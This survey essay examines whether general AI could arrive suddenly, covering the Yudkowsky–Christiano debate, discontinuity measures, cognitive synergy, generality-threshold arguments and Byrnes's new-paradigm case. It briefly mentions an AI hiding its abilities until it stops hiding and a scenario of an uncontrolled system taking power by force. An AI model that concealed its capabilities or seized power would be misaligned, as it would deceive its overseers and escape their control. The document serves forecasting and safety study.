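# Whether general AI could arrive abruptly while narrower AI systems are still weak

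## The question and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and perform roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some researchers think AI could look weak until shortly before it becomes general. In that scenario, engineers would supply one last missing piece, and an unimpressive system would become powerful within months or sooner. Other researchers expect that before anybody builds a powerful system, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already useful enough for everybody to notice.

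The answer affects how people should prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the debate, gradual progress would let developers test systems slightly below human level and give governments time to react. If progress is sudden, researchers would need to have the technical work on safety ready in advance, without trial and error on similar systems.

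### Narrow, sub-general and general systems

A narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A general system is an AGI in the sense given above. A sub-general system is any system short of that, including both Deep Blue and a broad system that can write, translate and program but lacks some ability that human work requires. Chess engines are weak evidence of how a broad system missing only one ability would behave once somebody added it.

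Authors define AGI differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can reason with general knowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight current definitions. One requires performing most economically valuable work at or above human level, and another requires automating nearly all of AI research. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) defines AGI as any system, or collection of systems, that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can. A large enough set of specialised programs would meet that definition, and there might never be a single machine whose arrival anyone could date.

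The choice of definition can change forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

Under some definitions, general AI would also arrive suddenly even if progress were steady. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on each. Suppose a system counted as general once it passed the human median on all ten. It could exceed the median on nine faculties for years and become general on the day it passed it on the tenth, even if all ten had improved at a constant rate. This suddenness would come only from the definition. A generality threshold,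 the point at which a system becomes general, matters if something else changes there, for instance if filling the last gap makes the system much better at everything it could already do.

### What "weak" can mean

A system may be weak because it does each task poorly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could attempt almost anything expressible in text but did much of it badly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky credited it with a "weirdly shallow kind of generality" in a written dialogue with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who holds the gradual view (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

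Deep Blue had the contrary weakness. It played better than any human and could do nothing else.

A system may also be strong at a valuable task and still change little outside its field. Yudkowsky's example was AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. He judged it good enough to start replacing other ways of finding them, but saw little effect on the wider world so far. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic.

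So "AI was weak until shortly before AGI" can mean at least three things, and one could be true while the others are false. Someone who looked only at economic statistics might conclude that AI was weak in the same year that a specialist saw superhuman performance in several fields.

### Four things that may change abruptly

"Abrupt" is just as ambiguous. Four separate things might jump.

| What changes | What it is | How one would notice |
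|---|---|---|
| Internal mechanism | The design of the system and the computation that training has produced in it | By inspecting the system |
| Underlying ability | The quantity that test scores reflect but do not measure directly | By inference from many tests |
| Score on a task | The result on one stated test, such as a chess rating | By running the test |
| Effect on the world | Changes in output, employment, military power or safety | From statistics and events, often late |

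Burnell and colleagues deliberately separate the first row from the rest. Their framework covers what a system accomplishes and is neutral about how. Davidson separates the last row by distinguishing a "capabilities takeoff" from an "impact takeoff". (Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, though Davidson's starting point is somewhat earlier.) His main measure for capability is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson concedes that there is no straightforward way to measure such a quantity today, which is the usual difficulty with underlying ability.

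A small change in mechanism can come with a large change in score. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which by his account added very little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in Go-playing strength. A score can also jump while ability grows gradually, as when a student who learns a little every week goes from failing a pass-or-fail exam to passing it.

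The connection between ability and effect is even looser. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, the only sign is a paper in a minor journal, but when it grows at the same rate from 66 to 200 in a later year, society is transformed.

The numbers in that story are arbitrary, but physics has real examples of the same pattern. Yudkowsky's example is the nuclear pile, an early type of reactor. Each generation of neutrons in the pile sets off fissions that release the next generation, and the multiplication factor is the ratio of one generation's size to that of the one before. Over ten thousand generations, the neutron population shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size if the factor is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. Adding a little more uranium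 is enough to move the pile from the first factor to the second. The chain reaction is an analogy for AI, and whether AI contains any such feedback is a separate question.

Abrupt gains in ability can also have slow effects. Davidson describes a world in which AI improves very fast, but regulation and safety concerns limit its use and ease only over decades. He also describes the reverse, in which regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until an uncontrolled system takes power by force. Here the effect is far more sudden than the growth in ability that led to it.

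Sarma and colleagues divide the path from ability to effect into three stages. First, a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Then it goes into widely used products. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between these stages have varied widely. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

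A capable system might also hide what it can do. Its scores would then stay flat while its ability rose, and outsiders would see a jump when it stopped hiding.

### How large a jump has to be

Whether a change is abrupt depends on what pace of progress was expected. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same improvement.

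AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* works through the arithmetic. Suppose that a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, that it had been rising by 2 units a year, and that a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. Five years have really passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a trend that rises in a straight line:

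size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly gain − years elapsed

When past growth was exponential, one counts doublings instead. Suppose a measure used to double every two years and then rises 32-fold in a single year. That is five doublings, which would have taken ten years at the old rate. Since only one year passed, the jump is nine years.

AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more "substantial" and one of a hundred years or more "large". It reserves "robust" for clear departures from an established trend, because a new point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. Because of the subtraction in the formula, if a field stands still for a century and then makes all of the expected progress at once, the size of the jump is zero, even if the change startles people at the time.

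Computer chess gives a real example. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and the rating of its best program rose unusually fast in 2007. AI Impacts estimated that the jump equalled a bit over five years of progress at previous rates. Its later page, *Historic trends in chess AI*, gives four years for what appears to be the same jump and dates it to 2008. Part of the rise came from hardware, because the association moved some programs to faster computers at about the time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook the previous leader. Both figures are under ten years, and the difference between them gives a fair idea of how much judgement goes into fitting a trend.

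Results also depend on the choice of measure. Progress in machines that remove seeds from cotton could be measured by the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it, or the number of machines in use, and a jump in one need not appear in the others. AI Impacts treats measures that start at zero separately. For example, the number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which the formula counts as infinitely many years of progress. The number of general AI systems will also go from zero to one if anyone builds one, and this alone is not evidence for or against an abrupt arrival.

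The ten-year threshold suits ships and cotton better than it suits AI. If a measure of AI ability doubles every six months, a jump of only two years multiplies it by sixteen. Developers and governments would surely care about that, so it makes sense to report AI jumps in months as well as years and to ask what each one meant in practice.

A discontinuity is also different from fast progress, since even extremely fast progress can follow its past trend exactly. The literature has muddled the two by using "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time than one with a jump.

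### The dispute since 2008

The modern argument began in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog. According to the foreword to their collected debate, the question was whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" (reprinted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*), and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people contributing many inventions over decades.

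Yudkowsky's main reason was that an AI might rewrite itself. His 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* added a second idea, the one at issue here. He wrote that the difference between chimpanzees and humans hints at "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He called this only a light suggestion, since millions of years separate the two species and the human mind may be the sum of many changes.

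In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that the arrival of powerful AI would be gradual, because a somewhat worse version would come first and would matter almost as much. He also proposed a test based on AI's effects on the world. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, and doubling in four requires growth of about 19% a year. A world that passed this test would therefore have had several years of extraordinary growth as a warning.

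Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in September 2021, and the two men then argued directly. They were closer on some matters than the labels suggest. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky granted that people could always look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the decisive one, but he argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the effect. He expected world output to grow at an ordinary rate until a sudden catastrophe.

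The broad systems available in 2021 were on the level of GPT-3. By late 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, a figure that Sarma and colleagues cite. In December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks worth a day or more of skilled work, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People disagree about whether such systems already count as general. Either way, the question is now whether systems that are broad and in many respects strong still lack something, and whether supplying it would change them suddenly.

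## Theoretical arguments that generality comes all at once

Arguments that general AI could arrive abruptly usually rest on one of two ideas: that the parts of a mind are of little use until they all work together, or that a system either has generality or lacks it, with no degrees in between. Language models are a test of both ideas, because they became useful while they still lacked abilities that human work requires.

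### Parts that work only together

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, tried to explain why nobody had a good test for being halfway to human-level AI. Both worked on OpenCog, a project to build a general system out of several cooperating programs. Researchers could easily propose tests for the finished product, such as having a robot complete university on the same terms as a human student. Tests of partial progress were harder to devise. One proposal was to send a robot into an unfamiliar house to make coffee. Some researchers thought only a system well advanced toward AGI could do it, while others expected somebody to pass with a program built for that test and little else.

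The explanation starts from cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2018) describes minds as having different kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and past experiences, each with its own way of creating knowledge. Each of these processes regularly gets stuck because it has too many possibilities to search, and synergy means that the others can then help it. For instance, a planner facing a million possible next steps might use the memory of past experiences to pick out the steps that worked last time.

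Goertzel and Wigmore imagine a system that needs ten components to reach human level. With eight it is dramatically impaired, and with six or seven perhaps it "can hardly do anything at all". They offer ten only as a simplification. No theorist has such a list, and different designs might need different components.

With synergy alone, tests could still show a project's progress, because a system with eight components would do better than one with seven. So Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger premise, tricky cognitive synergy, which holds that for any given task, somebody could write a much simpler program that beats the six-component system. They suggest that a component that has to cooperate with many others may be harder to build, and may have to be more complicated, than one that works alone. This matched their experience with OpenCog, where fitting a process tightly to the others took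 more work than preparing a similar one for use by itself.

To see how the premises combine, suppose that a general system needs ten parts, and that its score on some test doubles with each part, reaching 100% with the tenth. Suppose also that a narrow tool built for the test scores 30%.

| Parts in place | General system (rounded) | Narrow tool | Record score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 30% | 30% |
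| 7 | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| 9 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 30% | 100% |

If the project adds one part a year, somebody who follows only the record score sees 30% for three years, then 50%, then 100%. The project's own developers see their score double every year and have no reason to be surprised. The narrow tool's higher score hides the general system's steady doubling from outsiders until late in the project.

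How late the general system overtakes a narrow tool depends on the tool's score. It passes a tool that scores 60% only when the tenth part is in place, but it passes one that scores 3% with the fifth. The timing depends just as much on the assumption that each part doubles the general system's score. If each part instead added ten percentage points, the general system would overtake the 30% tool with its fourth part and would score 60% with six.

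The premise also concerns one test at a time. In the email discussion that followed the post, Russell Wallace objected that a single test is a poor measure of generality and that a compound test of many different tasks would be better. Goertzel answered that different weightings of the tasks would put different systems ahead. That reply is weak when the systems differ greatly in breadth. If the narrow tool from the example scores nothing on ninety-nine of a hundred unrelated tasks, it averages 0.3%, while the system with eight parts averages 25%. Engineers could build a hundred tools, one for each task, but the collection would fail at another unrelated task.

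Language models provided similar evidence against the stronger premise. A single early model could draft letters, translate and write code, and for many such jobs nobody had a simple program that did better. Yet these models had no lasting memory of their conversations and could not go on learning after training, so on the synergy view they lacked at least two important parts. They should have been nearly useless, or at least worse at every task than some simple program written for it.

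Under the post, Josh Jordan asked why the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing text, was not a fair measure of progress toward AGI. Goertzel agreed that a humanlike mind linked to a compressor would probably do very well. But he thought that small gains would come from tinkering with existing compressors, that dramatic gains were extremely hard, and that "intermediate progress may not be feasible". Compressing text and predicting it are mathematically almost the same task, and developers train language models largely by having them predict text. As the models got better at prediction, they also became more useful for many other tasks, so intermediate progress turned out to be feasible, at least by that route.

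The human brain is also ambiguous evidence for the synergy view. Goertzel and Wigmore write that two thirds of a brain may not be much use. Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, agreed that planning depends on many processes working together, so trouble with planning seldom reveals which process an injury has damaged. But he also noted that researchers can split self-control and decision-making into many parts by studying which parts different injuries impair. A patient who loses only one of these parts can still do a great deal.

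Goertzel's later, formal definition of synergy does not make the last part decisive. Two processes have synergy if, when one gets stuck, getting unstuck takes less effort with the other's help than alone. The effort saved can be large or small, and Goertzel refers to the degree of synergy in a design. In his 2011 post he hoped for theorems about synergy, and he presents the 2018 paper as a step toward proving some.

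If tricky synergy held for some design, Goertzel and Wigmore conclude, its developers would not need to worry much about impressive intermediate results, because a lack of them would not show that the project was on the wrong path. But it would not show that the project was on the right path either, and a hopeless project would look the same from outside as a nearly finished one. Richard Loosemore, another researcher in the field, wrote in the comments that developers may get stuck if a small improvement in behaviour requires a large and hard-to-find change in the mechanism. So this kind of sensitivity makes success less likely, but more likely to be abrupt if it comes.

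### Generality as a yes-or-no property

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argued that a system is either generally intelligent or not, with nothing in between. Ruthenis also claimed that a system that crosses this line becomes far more capable than any that has not.

The claim that generality comes all at once is modeled on Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if, with enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. An ordinary laptop qualifies, apart from its limited memory, because it can follow stored instructions of any kind, including instructions for imitating other computers. A pocket calculator that only does arithmetic does not qualify, and making it faster would not change that. A machine that falls just short of Turing-completeness can never perform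 some computations, however long it runs.

Ruthenis thinks that minds have a similar line. A general mind can form a concept of anything that mathematics can describe, and it can combine simple things into new units, such as chess moves into a strategy or traders into a market. It must also be able to plan with a concept it has only just formed. For example, a person who had forgotten tic-tac-toe could be told the rules and given an hour to think before playing a few rounds against a machine that moves at random. They would probably win easily, because they could work out from the rules alone that the centre square is valuable. Ruthenis thinks that animals learn what a thing is good for only by dealing with it, as when they taste a new fruit.

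Ruthenis argues that humans are general in this sense because nobody has yet found anything that people cannot model with pen and paper. If minds differed in what they could think about at all, some animals would presumably do clever things for reasons that no human could work out. An octopus, for example, might regularly benefit from a sequence of actions whose success biologists could not explain, but nothing like this seems to happen.

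Critics who replied to Ruthenis mostly disputed that a sharp threshold implies a sudden change. One pointed out that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low and that there is no higher one beyond it. A computer with a single instruction can be Turing-complete, and so is Rule 110, a rule that sets the colour of each cell in a row from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If minds resemble computers in this respect, fairly simple AI systems may have crossed the threshold long ago, and the gains since then have come from more memory, better methods and more knowledge. This fits the history of computing, in which general-purpose computers passed the threshold decades ago and programmers have combined them with planning algorithms in many ways without producing a general intelligence.

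Ruthenis replied that a general planning method is useful only to a mind that already has a rich model of the world and many rules of thumb. Otherwise, Ruthenis argued, the AI researchers of the last century, who wrote out logical rules by hand, would have succeeded. The reply is reasonable, but it considerably weakens the case for generality arriving all at once. It implies that what a system can do depends heavily on how much it knows, and knowledge can build up gradually.

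Another critic accepted that universality is binary but expected the qualities behind it, such as the complexity and generality of a system's learned rules of thumb, to grow fairly smoothly until they were sufficient. The change would be like a child growing past one metre, which happens on a particular day without anything else about the child changing. On this view, a system could become universal without anyone noticing, and today's language models might already be universal.

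Ruthenis answered that universality would let a system sustain its own progress. A general system can build new concepts on its earlier ones and so advance by thinking, whereas a sub-general system needs outside correction, for example by trial and error, whenever it meets something new. The critic granted that this would create a new feedback loop, but saw no reason why it should be much stronger than those already running, such as AI tools that help people do AI research. Ruthenis thought it would be, because existing scientific data may already contain enough to settle many undiscovered laws. Programs that predict protein shapes, for example, had found better methods than people had, using data that people already possessed. The dispute was now about the strength of a feedback loop, which an analogy with Turing-completeness cannot settle.

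Another suggestion from the same discussion shows that a real threshold can come with plenty of warning. The endless sum 1 + r + r² + r³ + … equals 1/(1 − r) when r is between 0 and 1. The sum is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8, and 10 when r is 0.9, and it becomes infinite at r = 1. Anyone measuring the sum as r increased would see it rise faster and faster before r reached 1. The reader who proposed this thought it odd to place GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at zero on a scale of general intelligence.

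### The change inside and the change outside

Ruthenis does not expect outsiders to notice when a system first becomes general. At first the general component might have very little computing power, and the rest of the system might seldom use it. The visible jump would come later, once further training had given the component control over the system's behaviour.

Ruthenis gives two reasons to doubt that this delay would give developers time to study a weak general system before it became a strong one. First, while the component is weak, nearly everything the system does still comes from specialised routines, so experiments would mostly teach developers about those routines. Second, the delay could be extremely short. Developers have already trained language models with huge amounts of data and computing power. If these models are not general, a method that made one general would apply to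 a system much larger than a minimal general mind requires, and the result might far surpass human level within a single training run.

One critic asked why the jump would not end at or below human level, since humans are general on this theory and an individual human cannot take over the world. Ruthenis answered that humans are limited by the size of their brains and their inability to rewrite their own instincts, and that there was no reason to expect an AI to stop at exactly the same limits. The critic replied that AI systems also depend on people for computing power and cannot normally rewrite themselves. Ruthenis still worried that developers would go on enlarging a system without realising what it had become.

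They might not realise it because a weak general system behaves much like a strong sub-general one. Ruthenis gave the example of language models, which can solve a small equation whose variable has a nonsense name, such as "vulpnftj", that almost certainly never appeared in their training data. One explanation is that training has given the model a routine with an empty slot for any variable's name. Larger routines might have slots for whole types of equation, board game or literary style. A large enough tree of these routines would cover nearly everything people ask about, even if the model never made a new one. Ruthenis described such a model, in psychologists' terms, as having a lot of crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and skill) but no fluid intelligence (the ability to deal with what is truly new).

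Ruthenis also uses this account to answer an objection from history. People once thought that logic, mathematics, planning, strategy games, language and art each required some general core, but engineers produced each ability without one. Critics take this record to suggest that no such core exists, whereas Ruthenis thinks it shows how much a large store of specialised routines can do.

It is hard to say what would count as evidence of the core. Ruthenis considered training a model only on what people knew up to some year and then asking it for discoveries made later. If the gap is short, the model might succeed by combining ideas that were already closely related. If the gap runs from 1940 to 2020, only a genius could succeed, so most humans would fail even though they are assumed to have general intelligence. Some intermediate gap might work in principle, but Ruthenis doubted that anybody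 could find it.

The argument included one testable claim. In discussing AI research assistants, Ruthenis wrote that a system short of AGI would not contribute novel results, that a system that did would be an AGI and a threat to human survival, and that there was nothing in between. Ruthenis's 2025 forecast, *A Bear Case*, similarly predicted that models up to GPT-6 would bring subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps". Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI was proving dozens of specialised theorems by the middle of 2026. Its author's mid-January prediction for the year about long software tasks already looked too cautious by early March.

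These proofs are a problem for the binary argument. Either the models that proved the theorems are not general, in which case sub-general systems can do original research, or they are general and became so without the dramatic rise in ability that was supposed to follow. They may also have become weakly general only recently, with the rise still to come. Nobody can rule this out by watching what the models do, but that also makes it a weak prediction.

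By September 2025, Ruthenis had separated generality from usefulness. In a comment on Zvi's blog survey of the field, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis called language models useful and gave about a 20% chance that scaling them up would lead to a transformative technology or catastrophe. Even if that happened, Ruthenis wrote, the models would not be AGI, and there was no reason to place them on a sliding scale toward it.

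The comment compared them to Cyc, a project whose staff entered some 30 million statements about the world, hoping that the program would start learning by itself once it had enough of them. The work took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Ruthenis argued that with unlimited resources, Cyc or even an enormous flowchart could closely imitate a general mind, but that the imitation would deteriorate quickly as computing power shrank. The comparison may be apt, but if an imitation could transform or destroy the world, AI could become powerful without crossing the threshold, and the date of the crossing would matter much less.

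### Deutsch's jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, reached a similar view well before Ruthenis. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes the main passages from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In the book, Deutsch predicts that AI will come about through a "jump to universality" from a far weaker starting point. He defines a universal mind as one that can explain anything that can be explained. He compares this to systems for writing numbers, some of which can only express numbers up to a certain size, while others can express any whole number.

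Deutsch expected a jump because general-purpose explanation, consciousness and related attributes seem to have arrived together in humans. He knew of no plausible argument that they could be achieved separately, so he tentatively assumed that they could not. This gives his conclusion only modest support, because the lack of an argument for separate steps is not evidence against them.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that adding more built-in functions to a program will never make it general. He writes that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves that lead toward a fixed goal. A general mind must be able to do the opposite. It could decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent another game. In a 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin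 School excerpted, Deutsch held that AGI research had made no progress in six decades. He was still sure that AGI is possible, because a computer can in principle emulate any physical object, including a brain.

Deutsch and Ruthenis disagree about what happens after the jump. In *The Deutsch Files II*, an interview with Naval (2024), Deutsch said that visitors from Alpha Centauri could have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but not ones that can compute more kinds of things. He likewise holds that a human brain can think anything an AGI can, and that technology can make up any difference in speed or memory. Deutsch supports a sudden change in mechanism, but he does not think it must change the world quickly, since on his account early humans could already think creatively and still hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years.

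His agreement with Ruthenis is also less independent than it looks, because both reason from the universality of computation. Readers of the 2011 passages objected that a universal computer would need unlimited memory, so no real machine is universal, and that for any given machine there are endlessly many programs too large to fit. A defender of Deutsch replied that people can always create more memory as they need it. Another reader distinguished computing from understanding, since somebody with enough paper and time could carry out a huge calculation without grasping what the result meant. A further comment was that if there were something no human could think of, no human could point to it, and this applies equally to Ruthenis's claim that people can model everything.

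Deutsch wrote in 2011 that chatbots might one day become much better at imitating humans, but that this would still not be a path to AI. His theory is as compatible with their success since then as it would have been with their failure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test in which a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had found the solution. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Such a test could confirm that a general system had arrived, but it would give no advance notice, because partial success at choosing and solving such a problem is difficult to define.

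### One missing piece

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more recent version of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that current systems are broad and useful, but suggest that poor long-term memory and the inability to keep learning may be holding AI back in a way that never hindered humans. Once developers fix those problems, they think, something may "click". They write that, for all anyone knows, any of a dozen factors could be the missing piece. Or several factors may all have to be good enough at once, in which case AI could be ahead in most of them and still be held back by the last.

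Their main reason for expecting any threshold is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, though they admit they can learn little from it. Because nobody knows what changed in our ancestors, nobody can tell how far a modern AI has to go. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or the missing step might take a new design and a decade of research. They also note that models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size is right. That is five successive quadruplings, which made the models much more useful but did not produce AGI.

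An example with invented figures shows how one piece could matter so much. Suppose that a long project requires ten abilities, that a failure in any one of them ruins the project, and that the failures are independent. If a system has nine of the abilities at 95% reliability but its memory is only 10% reliable, it completes about 6% of projects (0.95 multiplied by itself nine times, then by 0.10). If its memory improves to 95%, it completes about 60%, with the other nine abilities unchanged.

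By the same arithmetic, if successive versions of the system have memories that are 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% reliable, they complete about 6%, 13%, 25% and 50% of projects. The share completed makes a surprising jump only if the last missing piece improves abruptly. For each candidate piece, the question is therefore whether developers could build a poor version first.

Developers could probably add memory in a weak form first and improve it gradually. One of the critics who answered Ruthenis in 2023 expected them to surround language models with tools, web search and a stored record of past events. Such a system would become general early, while still weak, and improve from there. Continual learning is more likely to produce a sudden jump. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter under Zvi's post, thought the lack of it was clearly what kept language models from being AGI in 2025. Nesov thought a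 method for continuing a model's training after release would probably not require larger models. Nobody could say how hard such a method would be to find, because researchers had only that year recognized it as an important obstacle. If it worked well from the start, developers could apply it at once to models that were already strong in most other respects, but if the first versions worked badly, users would see a series of improvements.

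Other authors name a different kind of missing piece, or deny that anything is missing. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, wrote *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* shortly after OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. He does not expect such strength in mathematics to carry over to the sciences. He argues that computers do well where the rules are fixed or somebody has already cleaned the data, but that scientists must also work as a community to agree on what counts as data and to invent new language for problems that nobody foresaw. If Collins is right, the missing piece is membership in that community. An AI would presumably gain it slowly and in public, so this gap gives little reason to expect general AI to arrive abruptly.

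The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks that AGI is already here. Sloan argues that language models came to do far more than they were built for, unlike single-purpose landmark systems such as AlphaGo, and that nobody will ever know exactly which model was the first AGI.

The missing-piece argument fits the history of language models better than the older arguments do, because it allows a system to be useful but incomplete. It fits partly because it is vague. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say which factor is missing or how much of it would be enough, so no amount of steady improvement can count against their argument. Researchers could test it only by supplying one candidate factor after another and measuring how much each helped.

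Strong language models also make Goertzel and Wigmore's argument relevant again, in an altered form. The hypothetical general system trailed a 30% tool until it had its ninth part and a 60% tool until it had its tenth, but a compound test would have shown its advantage earlier, because the tool could do only one thing. A new project based on different principles would now compete against language models that do well on most of the tasks in any such test, so it might look inferior on every task until it was nearly complete.

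## The argument that an undiscovered kind of AI could overtake today's systems

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, expects something like this. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a small group working on an obscure method could take it from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence within two years. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field.

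In this argument, the system that stays weak until late is an early form of a new paradigm, a new basic way of building AI. Language models, the current paradigm, may by then be strong, profitable and in use everywhere. People would still get little warning, because they would be watching language models rather than early systems built the new way.

### A learning algorithm that nobody has found

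Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI. It should be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, just as people can without help from any other kind of mind. Language models can do parts of such a project, but people have to assign the tasks and keep the project on course. Byrnes predicts that this will always be true, no matter what further training or tools developers add.

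Byrnes cites the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as evidence that a better method exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it starts out more or less uniform and random, and that a single learning algorithm gives it nearly all its abilities. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. If one were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into software that sees, talks and does science, but so far they have produced only toy simulations.

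Someone who doubts this account of the cortex can still accept a weaker version of the argument. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and it changed little after humans and chimpanzees separated. Humans used that one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has an obvious connection to survival on the savannah. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks that language models lack it and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

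A system with such a core would not need separate development for each job. Many economists expect people to adapt AI to every new industry, and many AI researchers expect AI systems to take over that work, but Byrnes expects it to become unnecessary. Similarly, a person learning to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot gets much better within a few hours, without any redesign of the human brain.

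The cortex proves that a general learning algorithm is possible, but that algorithm may not differ much from those already in use. One reader objected that neuroscientists might fail to recognise a familiar algorithm in living tissue. The reader also noted that several newer designs match the transformer, the standard design of language models, but don't substantially beat it. This suggests that most gains come from scale, whichever design developers choose, in which case there may be no undiscovered algorithm to find.

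### Why early versions would look useless

Language models became useful quickly because they learned to imitate human writing by predicting text. Byrnes argues that this imitation gives them powerful abilities early but naturally limits them to what people already know.

He thinks that a brain-like system would learn differently from a language model. A person who hears a puzzling remark usually asks what it means rather than repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language around them invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language. A language model trained on text without any grammar would not invent one.

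Because a brain-like system must build up its understanding from nothing, it would spend a long time being worse than language models at anything people would pay for. Byrnes compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming, a branch of computing that most people ignore, though it has some enthusiasts and a few niche products. To attract wider attention, the system would have to use language and do intellectual work that language models cannot do. Byrnes thinks any obstacle to superintelligence would also have kept the system from getting that far, so one that did would need little further work to become superintelligent.

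Byrnes's analogy is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going from there to far beyond any human took very little. He expects a brain-like system to make the same jump with similarly little work, since engineers could run it faster, enlarge it, copy it and let the copies share what they learn.

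His estimates for the new paradigm are guesses, and he presents them as such:

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | Millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years | 5 years from the first large language models to GPT-4 |
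| Hardware to train a human-level system from scratch | About one consumer graphics card | Large data centres for language models |
| Length of that training on about ten data-centre chips | A couple of weeks | Decades for a human |

The zero in the second row is for the case where a single training run takes a system past both points, perhaps in the same week.

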